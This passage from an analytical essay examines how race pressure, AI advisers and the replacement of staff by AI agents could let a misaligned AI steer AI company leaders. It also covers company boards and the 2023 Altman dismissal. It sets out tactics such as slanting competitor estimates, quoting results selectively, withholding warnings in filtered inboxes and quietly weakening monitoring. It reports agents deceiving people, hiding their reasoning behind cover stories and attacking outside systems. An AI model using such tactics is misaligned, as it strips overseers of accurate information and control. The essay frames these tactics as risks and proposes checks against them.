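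s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e.

The leading team chooses s = Δ/e, the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the runner-up to overtake it, or complete safety if its lead, Δ, is larger than e. The leading team therefore takes more risk when a rival is close behind.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know no one's capability, not even their own. The table shows results from their formulas for capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

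| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

*Chance that the race ends in disaster*

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous. When five teams compete and none knows any team's capability, including its own, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it expects the risks it takes with its own AI to matter only that often. Yet cutting precautions still raises its chance of winning as much as it would against one rival. When everyone's capability is public, adding teams also makes the top two likely to be closer in capability. But if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the danger, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win.

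The danger increases when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because some then cut precautions to avoid losing the race. A team that knows it is weak does this to compensate, and so does a leader who knows a rival is close. Teams without this knowledge all choose the same moderate level of precaution.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the first team to finish wins everything, that each team chooses its precautions once, and that precautions make the winner's AI safer but can only hurt a team's chance of winning. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disputes that precautions can only hurt. He says many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that competitors became much more interested in the practice once the recruits told them so. If safety attracts good staff and customers, precautions hurt a team's chance of winning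 less than the model implies. Finishing first may also be worth less than the model assumes while several companies keep releasing similar products.

### Changing a decision by changing an estimate

Real leaders have only an estimate of Δ, which an AI may have written. Suppose e is 1 and the company's true lead is 0.6. With accurate information, the company would choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be 40%. If the AI reports a lead of 0.3, the company chooses 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%, although it would have won the race anyway. The AI has lowered the company's safety level without recommending that it do so, because the leader reasoned from the number the AI supplied.

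The AI may be able to make a rival seem closer without lying. Job advertisements, chip purchases and rumours might suggest that the rival is between two and eight months behind. The AI could fairly summarise that evidence as either "possibly as little as two months" or "probably about five". This uncertainty also makes the model's finding that ignorance is safest less reassuring, because companies that don't know how close their rivals are tend to guess. A company that trusts a bad guess behaves as a fully informed team would if the guess were true.

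Anthropic's policy ties one of its commitments to an estimate of its lead over competitors. The commitment applies if the company has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its researchers or greatly accelerate AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic would then delay as needed to show that it had contained catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". An AI that analysed competitors could end the delay by reporting that one had nearly caught up. It could also keep the commitment from applying by leaving the evidence unclear.

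Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, so the estimate alone wouldn't decide whether it pauses. Anthropic also warns in its policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, they may have manipulated the evidence. But that warning is about assessing threats from AI, and a briefing on a competitor's progress may not look like safety evidence.

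OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has a provision for when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A release is a better trigger than a claim that a rival is about to finish a model, because staff can confirm a release without asking an AI.

### How threats narrow a company

Race pressure may also change who makes decisions and what they know. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) proposes that when an organisation's vital interests are threatened, its members take in less information through fewer channels, control moves to fewer people higher up, and the organisation then falls back on what it already does best. If this is right, a close race concentrates authority and isolates leaders from dissent without a misaligned AI having to do either.

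Staw and colleagues predict that a group will rally behind its leader and ignore unusual views when it blames an outsider for a threat and expects to prevail. If the group blames itself or expects to lose, they predict that leaders will become less secure, dissent will grow and control will loosen. So an AI trying to create a small, obedient circle around the chief executive would do best to describe a dangerous rival that the company could still beat. A report that the company had fallen hopelessly behind might start an argument about who should be in charge. Staw and colleagues also noticed that an external threat was present in every case Irving Janis used to develop his theory of groupthink, so the threat may explain groupthink better than the group's closeness does.

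Falling back on habit can be sensible when conditions change slowly. It is more dangerous when they change radically and old lessons no longer apply, as in AI development. A frontier developer's most practised habit is probably training and releasing models. A company that had regularly rehearsed stopping a training run might fall back on that instead.

The evidence for threat rigidity is weaker than its popularity suggests. The 1981 paper reviewed earlier studies that used the word "threat" in different ways, and many of the studies on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) found that later researchers had often neglected the theory's assumptions, and called for work on which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions. A recent test, *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms’ R&D Dynamism* (Asija and Ringov), used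 a quasi-natural experiment, in which outside events rather than researchers expose some companies to a threat. It found that companies at risk of losing knowledge could become more rigid in their research, though some remained adaptable. AI companies have good reason to fear such losses, but nobody seems to have tested the theory on them.

### How leaders responded in 2026

The most visible decisions of late 2026 were to slow down. OpenAI and then Anthropic paused some training after their AI agents attacked outside systems. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's pause covered unreleased models and lasted several weeks. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, partly because AI had become much better at building AI. According to *Who Should Pace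 the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably.

These threats came from the companies' own models, and some staff dissented openly, as threat-rigidity theory would predict. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) describes an Anthropic employee who quit in September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. A colleague who had stayed at the company agreed with him publicly. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reports that 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development.

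On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

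The six-week delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that the AI Futures Project's model estimated a median postponement of two to three days, probably a slight underestimate.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The forecasters expect that doing so throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they could share errors.

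Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. He and the forecasters don't necessarily disagree, because six weeks can matter a great deal to a company's commercial position and very little to when dangerous capabilities arrive. But an AI adviser could choose which figure to show a chief executive. An adviser that opposed a delay could say that the company would lose six weeks of a lead of perhaps three months, and that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Both statements would be defensible, and together they would make waiting look pointless.

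The delay is evidence against the idea that leaders always speed up under race pressure. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown, and in the race model a team with a comfortable lead can take more precautions. OpenAI's earlier pause may be better evidence that leaders can resist the pressure, since Karpf described OpenAI as losing to Anthropic, though it had just had a serious incident. Outsiders also can't confirm how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause.

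*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react if a competitor used the six weeks to overtake the company, but a leader who is told that investors will always punish a delay can now cite a counterexample.

The Pentagon threatened Anthropic in a different way by designating it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Anthropic went to court, and a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction after finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech, but the dispute continued.

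A chief executive in this position might come to see the government as an enemy, and an AI could encourage that view as a way to argue for hiding test results from officials. Amodei's public position instead moved toward government oversight when his November essay proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models, including ones a company uses only internally. A leader who had turned against the government would not respond this way, though the essay doesn't show how he makes decisions in private.

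It is harder to tell whether leaders centralised control, because Anthropic restricted information inside the company and gave outsiders more of it in the same year. In July, it stopped promising to share fully unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and now promises them to at least 200 employees, so fewer people will see all the evidence. It said that some of the information was very sensitive and the company was growing. But in April it had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of those reports, and by November it had begun working with outside evaluators who are meant to have roughly the same access as an employee.

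### What would an AI add?

Race pressure can change leaders' decisions without any AI steering them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". There is no sign that an AI persuaded the company to do this. If a leader would have made the same choice without an AI's influence, it is hard to say that an AI steered them.

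This objection is strong against treating a rushed decision as evidence of steering, but weaker against the claim that race pressure increases exposure to it. In the earlier testing example, the leader should release the model once the chance of falling behind passes 8%. A relaxed leader who puts the chance at 2% will change course only if the AI persuades them that it is over four times as high. A worried leader who already puts it at 7% needs to move by only slightly more than one percentage point. Competition is most of the reason for the worried leader's decision to release, but the AI still changes the decision.

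A leader who fears a rival wants less monitoring and a better model as soon as possible. A misaligned model might also try to reduce monitoring, but it might try to delay its own replacement. If the model kept mentioning the rival when the company discussed monitoring, but played down the same rival when the company discussed replacing the model, competition alone would not explain the pattern. A company could check for this by asking the model to estimate the rival's progress in both contexts.

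The company could also check an AI adviser's past estimates of rivals' progress, since rivals eventually release their models and show how far along they were. If the adviser's errors were equally likely in either direction, the chance that nine or more of its ten estimates would make a rival look further along than it was would be only about 1%. Anxious human analysts may exaggerate too, so the company would need their forecasts for comparison, written before they saw the AI's. This method could miss a capable AI that gave honest estimates for years and saved a slanted one for the decision that mattered most to its goals. For such an important decision, the leader needs at least one estimate from people who gathered their own evidence.

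## Inside AI companies: AI advisers and the replacement of staff

AI now does much of the work at frontier developers, so a leader may struggle to get an opinion from someone who gathered their own evidence. Many staff who used to write code and run experiments now direct AI agents that do it. Some chief executives have also begun to use agents for information that once came from colleagues.

### How much of the work AI does

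As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic suspects this estimate is also somewhat high.

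Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team from the research organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to estimate how much AI assistance was speeding up improvement in the models themselves. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

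People at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on. In one project, the company gave Claude agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. Humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. But a misaligned AI would have a strong interest in this research, since the findings could determine how well humans supervise its successors.

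Claude is less reliable at judging what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest a next step without showing them what came next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If every decision resembled one of these two groups, the AI would be the better guide only if more than two-thirds of researchers' choices were wrong turns. Anthropic reports the second result in a footnote. An AI adviser could argue for more authority by quoting only the first result to a chief executive, without saying anything false.

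Claude was also the judge in both tests. It decides which coding sessions count as successes in Anthropic's statistics, and it reviews proposed changes to the codebase, most of which it wrote. Automated review is useful because human reviewers can't keep up with the volume of code, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But Betley and colleagues found that Claude slightly favours answers labelled as Claude's, so it may overrate its own work.

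The change also affects how much employees know about one another's work. One Anthropic employee said that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and that each request to Claude was now "a lost bid for human collaboration". Those favours also helped employees learn about problems on other teams. Another employee said that on days when everything broke, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An employee in that position would find it hard to contradict an AI's account of the project.

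### Executives' own AI agents

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is building an AI agent to help him do his job, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in *What Mark Zuckerberg's AI sidekick could teach CEOs about leading by example* (Zillman, 2026). The agent already finds information that he would normally have to get through several layers of employees (The Decoder, *Meta boss Zuckerberg reportedly builds personal AI agent and plans flatter hierarchies*). Meta, which had about 78,000 employees, was also planning to remove some of those layers.

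An agent like this could make a leader better informed. Managers flatter chief executives and soften bad news, and a leader who can search the company's records directly may discover what they left out. But some of those managers know that a figure is misleading or that a test was badly designed, and a leader who bypasses them may not find out. Zuckerberg can still read the documents and call whoever wrote them if the agent only finds them, but if he comes to rely on its summaries, he will depend on one imperfect system to select what he sees instead of many imperfect people.

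OpenAI's Sam Altman went from imagining such agents to using one in about a year. In the November 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he described a future in which colleagues' AI agents would "work most stuff out and escalate to us when necessary". Asked how far OpenAI was from using this internally, he said "very far". By autumn 2026, he said that OpenAI's always-on agent, Dot, sorted the problems that used to fill his early mornings and flagged only the urgent ones.

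Sorting messages may give an AI more influence than answering questions does, because the leader never sees the messages it holds back. A misaligned agent could class a safety researcher's warning as something to deal with next week, after the release. An assistant who checked a random 20 of 200 held-back messages would have only a 10% chance of finding any particular warning. A company would learn more by sending the chief executive some invented warnings and counting how many got through.

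Altman also gave up a form of oversight without any persuasion. He had been certain he would never let OpenAI's coding agent work on his computer without asking permission at each step. In a remark quoted in The AI Corner's *Sam Altman watched 900 million people talk to one personality every week*, he said he "lasted a few hours" before the requests annoyed him so much that he turned them off. The stakes were small, and there is no sign that the agent misused its freedom. But monitoring at a company is a similar daily inconvenience, and its benefits may never be visible.

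Altman has considered going much further. Constellation Insights' *OpenAI's Altman on fully AI companies, open source, infrastructure* (2026) reported him saying he often thinks through how OpenAI could be "fully AI". Angelo (2026) reported his prediction that superintelligence would eventually run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me". In the November interview he had said he would be ashamed if another big company had an AI chief executive before OpenAI did. According to The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO*, he later changed his mind because people want to know which person is responsible for a company's decisions. That is a good reason to keep a human chief executive, but if an AI supplies the facts, the options and the recommendation, that person can be responsible for decisions the AI has in effect made.

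Most executives are far from this point. Zillman cites a survey of more than 6,000 senior leaders in four countries, co-authored by the economist Nicholas Bloom, in which nearly 70% used AI at work for less than an hour a week and 28% did not use it at all. Leaders of AI companies probably use it far more, and Meta has made the impact of employees' AI use part of their performance reviews. Still, the accounts of Zuckerberg's and Altman's agents concern information and routine tasks. Neither man has described asking an AI whether to release a model or how closely to monitor one.

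### Employees as a check

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and officials to run the country, and a chief executive needs engineers. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, bases one of its main arguments on this dependence. People who have to carry out an order can refuse, and a leader who expects refusal may never give the order. Once AI systems can do these people's work, the leader no longer needs their cooperation.

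The paper is mostly about governments and armies, but one example is an AI project that trains a system to replace senior engineers. The system follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system will then do things a human engineer might have refused to do, including altering the next generation of models to serve one person.

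Employees don't always use their leverage to restrain a leader. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. But they had that leverage only because the company needed them.

Replacing staff with AI agents could weaken this check. Suppose a chief executive wants to delete the records of a failed safety test. Twenty employees would have to help, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Suppose AI agents then replace fifteen of the twenty. If the agents are copies of one model, they will probably all respond alike, so they provide one chance of an objection instead of fifteen.

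| Who would carry out the order | Chance of a refusal or report |
|---|---:|
| Twenty employees | 64% |
| Five employees and an AI with a 50% chance of objecting | 61% |
| Five employees and an AI with a 5% chance of objecting | 26% |
| Five employees and a misaligned AI that wants the records deleted | 23% |

A model that reliably objected to bad orders could replace most of the staff with little loss of protection, and might even increase it. Forethought expects developers to face pressure to build AI systems that respect laws and ethical norms as well as their leaders' instructions. But a model that is only as likely to object as an ordinary employee provides almost as little protection as a misaligned one. Most of the loss comes from replacing fifteen independent people with a single model.

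Those figures don't account for other changes in the five remaining employees, who might understand less of what the company was doing or worry that they would be the next to lose their jobs.

### When the AI workforce is misaligned

Forethought's main argument assumes that the AI systems obey, so the leader gains the power that employees lose. If the systems are misaligned, much of that power goes to them instead. If the chief executive became suspicious and ordered closer monitoring, AI agents would write the monitoring software, test it and report on how well it worked. Human engineers who disliked an order might argue or resign, which the chief executive would notice, but misaligned agents could do the work slightly badly, and there might be nobody left who could tell. A leader who replaces staff to avoid their objections could therefore end up depending on AI agents that can block any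 order without being noticed.

Before that point, replacing staff with AI agents makes steering the leader more worthwhile. Today, an AI that persuades a chief executive to cut monitoring still needs the monitoring team to go along with it. If agents do that team's work, persuading the chief executive may be enough.

The argument doesn't transfer perfectly from obedient AI to misaligned AI. Employees could help a misaligned AI as well as object to it, so a company with fewer employees gives it fewer people to recruit. A leader who can still rehire people and run older systems can also recover from the mistake, though a company in a close race might be very reluctant to do so.

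*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a similar loss of control that requires neither an ambitious leader nor a scheming AI. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they depend on human labour and participation. As AI replaces people one task at a time, these institutions have less need to respond to what people want. In a company, each replacement might save money and improve the work, so the check that employees provide could disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

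Steering and gradual disempowerment would look different from inside a company. An AI steering the company's leaders would push particular decisions toward its own ends, for instance by arguing for lighter monitoring and against its own replacement. Gradual disempowerment would leave staff less able to change the company's course in any direction. A company could look for this loss of influence by tracking whether employees' objections change decisions less often as AI agents take over more work. The two could occur together, since staff who have lost the habit of objecting are unlikely to notice that an AI is steering decisions.

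### What outside assessors have looked for

In February and March 2026, METR carried out the broadest outside assessment so far of the AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it.

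METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. An agent that sorts a chief executive's messages has permission to run, so it could slant what he sees for months without counting as a rogue deployment. METR's conclusion therefore provides little evidence about the danger of steering.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of adversaries. Steering an executive would require all three. On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. These findings are nine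 months old, and METR expected the danger from rogue deployments to grow substantially within months.

METR openly acknowledged how much it depended on the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it needed good relationships with the companies. A commenter on its summary wrote that the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

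METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. A repeat that covered advice to leaders would need evidence beyond the agents' code and activity logs, such as the summaries that executives received and the documents behind them.

The companies' own risk reports have also concentrated on what AI systems might do by themselves. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's claim that two of its models posed no significant risk of "autonomous actions" that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A decision that an executive makes on an AI's advice does not clearly count as an autonomous action by the AI. Anthropic's February 2026 report did examine the manipulation of decision-makers, but it covered only major governments in detail.

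A company's executives also rely on these reports when they decide whether a model is safe to use. METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. There is no sign that an AI caused either disagreement, but both show that informed people can read the same evidence differently, which gives a misaligned AI room to slant an assessment without saying anything absurd.

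To correct a slanted assessment, an outside reviewer must see more than the assessment itself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. If an AI had kept a worrying test out of that version, the reviewers would have had no way to know. In October, Anthropic, which says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, announced a better arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A METR team began to receive access similar to an employee's. With this access, the team could ask the people who ran a test what happened, provided that people rather than an AI had run it.

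### Employees' fears about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several employees of frontier companies said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

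These sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. An executive who disagrees with them may also have heard all their arguments and weighed them differently. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed to its delay in training a recent model and said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

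If the employees are right, their leaders are easier to steer, because a leader who has lost touch with the technical staff has to learn about the risks from someone or something else. But outsiders know about the dispute because people inside the companies described it to a journalist, which is evidence that employees still act as a check. AI could take over their coding more easily than it could replace them in that role.

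Mills also reported that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. In the spring, METR had thought that monitoring models by reading their reasoning was likely to work. If Mills's sources are right, this monitoring has since become less reliable, and a company would find it harder to tell whether an AI adviser had an ulterior motive for a recommendation.

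Both companies are debating a proposal to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally. This would keep the models from outside criminals, but executives and researchers would still consult them. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

A misaligned AI would not need to steer leaders who chose to hand it their decisions. Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that executives at rival companies were objecting to the idea, which they considered common inside Anthropic, that people should give superintelligent AI some decision-making power. Critics said this would put humanity on a slippery slope to giving up free will. Meta's top AI leader, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman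 said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Supporters of handing decisions to AI argue that if an AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, people could die because humans insisted on staying in control. They draw a comparison with self-driving cars, which they say people should use more once statistics show they are safer than human drivers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" society will want to turn decisions over to AI. He has also said there will be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

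Anthropic replied that Amodei has often publicly advocated human control of AI, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Some of the evidence against the company is thin, including a slide from several years ago, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The critics are also competitors, and some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing over decisions to AI is feeding a public backlash. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that people who work on AI safety very commonly expect such a handover, but don't always think it is good.

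The comparison with cars works poorly for the decisions that matter most to AI steering. Cars make millions of trips, and police and insurers record the crashes, but a frontier developer might make only 30 major release decisions in several years. An AI with a 10% chance of giving disastrous advice each time would have about a 4% chance of getting through all 30 without a disaster, so even a perfect record could not establish that the risk was much below 10%. Unlike a car, an AI may also have a stake in how closely it is monitored. Someone could therefore accept the argument for driving and medicine and still want humans to decide how to monitor AI.

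Leaders' stated views are a poor guide to how much they delegate. Altman defends human agency, but he lets an agent choose which problems reach him each morning. Amodei expects AI to take over some critical decisions, but his company has delayed a model and invited outsiders to inspect its work. A leader who thinks a handover to AI is inevitable might still ask for less evidence before delegating a particular decision, and an AI adviser could encourage this by saying that people will soon delegate that decision anyway.

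Training Claude not to undermine oversight addresses only part of this problem. If a chief executive freely decides to stop reviewing an AI's recommendations, the AI can accept that decision without resisting or deceiving anyone. Ensuring that the review continues requires a person or body with the authority to tell the chief executive to keep checking the recommendations.

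## Company documents: who can overrule the chief executive

At most companies, the board of directors can overrule the chief executive, whom it hires and can dismiss. The board may never use this authority if its members owe their seats to the chief executive, and it may not know when to step in if it hears only what the chief executive chooses to report. A board that does act can still fail. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned to the job within days.

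### Who the directors answer to

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies with a public mission in their charters. Delaware law requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated public benefit. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that neither the statute nor the courts have specified how to balance these when they conflict.

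Public benefit corporation status mainly protects directors from lawsuits by investors if they put safety ahead of profit, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explained in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), but it doesn't require them to do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form lets directors consider the public without making them accountable to it. A company can also give up the status. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and stopped being one in 2024.

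Super-voting shares affect who elects the directors. If founders own a fraction f of the shares and each of their shares carries k votes, while everyone else's carries one, the founders' part of the vote is

kf / (kf + 1 − f).

Founders whose shares carry ten votes each need only about 9% of the shares to control half the votes, if all other shares carry one. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Unequal voting rights protect founders from investors who want faster profits, but also from investors who rightly see that a founder's judgement is poor.

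Mission directors are chosen by a body with a public purpose, such as a nonprofit or a trust. Fried and Reiter call them "self-appointed mission guardians" because the people in charge choose their own successors. Their job is to ask whether the company should wait, so they seem well placed to restrain a chief executive whom an AI has persuaded that the company must act now. The only mission directors who have tried to remove a frontier developer's chief executive are those who dismissed Sam Altman.

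### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023, the directors of OpenAI's parent nonprofit elected one another and had full authority over its for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft held 49%. Investors had received a written warning that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

The board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, its chair; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. At noon on November 17, on a video call without Brockman, Altman learned that he was losing both his job and his board seat. Brockman resigned in protest. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice.

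The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, which made its job harder. It gave no examples. According to later press reports collected by Fried and Reiter, the directors learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Fried and Reiter think the directors were at least partly worried that Altman was commercialising products too hastily and with too little openness.

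Over the next five days, the directors lost the support of nearly everyone they needed. Microsoft publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI while privately pressing for Altman's return. Other investors, led by Thrive Capital, also campaigned for his return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it couldn't be their duty to let the company die. One director answered that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission".

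On November 19, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that it stood by its decision. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team. The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman and now said he regretted doing so.

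The board gave in on November 22. Altman became chief executive again, every remaining director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March. Murati and Sutskever eventually left to start rival companies.

The directors had the legal power to choose a chief executive, and no court or shareholder vote reversed their dismissal of Altman. But if nine-tenths of the staff had moved to Microsoft, a new chief executive would have had little left to run. Employees can refuse a leader's bad order, but they can also defeat a board that is trying to restrain the leader. The staff's motives in 2023 were probably mixed. Many admired Altman or thought the board had been reckless, and many also expected to sell some of their stake in the company in a deal that Thrive was arranging.

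### What the board got wrong

The law firm WilmerHale later investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board. It concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal (Stokel-Walker, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, 2026). According to the summary that OpenAI published, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The summary also said the board had moved too fast, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the directors who received it had gained their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back.

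Others interpret the episode differently. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors nearly wiped out the investors and got the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed while they and the most safety-minded researchers left. Toner and McCauley concluded in the *Economist* that AI companies can't govern themselves. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that former directors have since testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk that Altman misled them, and that a jury decided the case against Musk in May 2026.

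These accounts are partly compatible, since the directors could have been right that they weren't getting the truth and still have handled the dismissal badly. They surprised their largest investor, chose an interim chief executive who turned against them, and gave the staff no reason to think Altman had done anything seriously wrong.

Even if the problem was candour and not safety, the case is relevant to AI steering, because a board can't oversee what it isn't told about. But steering would be harder to detect than a lack of candour. If a chief executive sincerely believed what a misaligned AI told him, he could tell the board everything he knew without lying, so a board checking for lies would not detect the steering.

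Suppose a board discovered that an AI had been slanting its chief executive's decisions. The evidence might be a pattern across hundreds of recommendations, each defensible alone, along with internal messages the board couldn't publish. Employees would see a successful leader dismissed for reasons that sounded vague. The board would do better to prepare an explanation the staff could check, agree on a successor they would accept, and talk to the main investors before dismissing the chief executive. It would have to keep those preparations off any system the suspect model could read.

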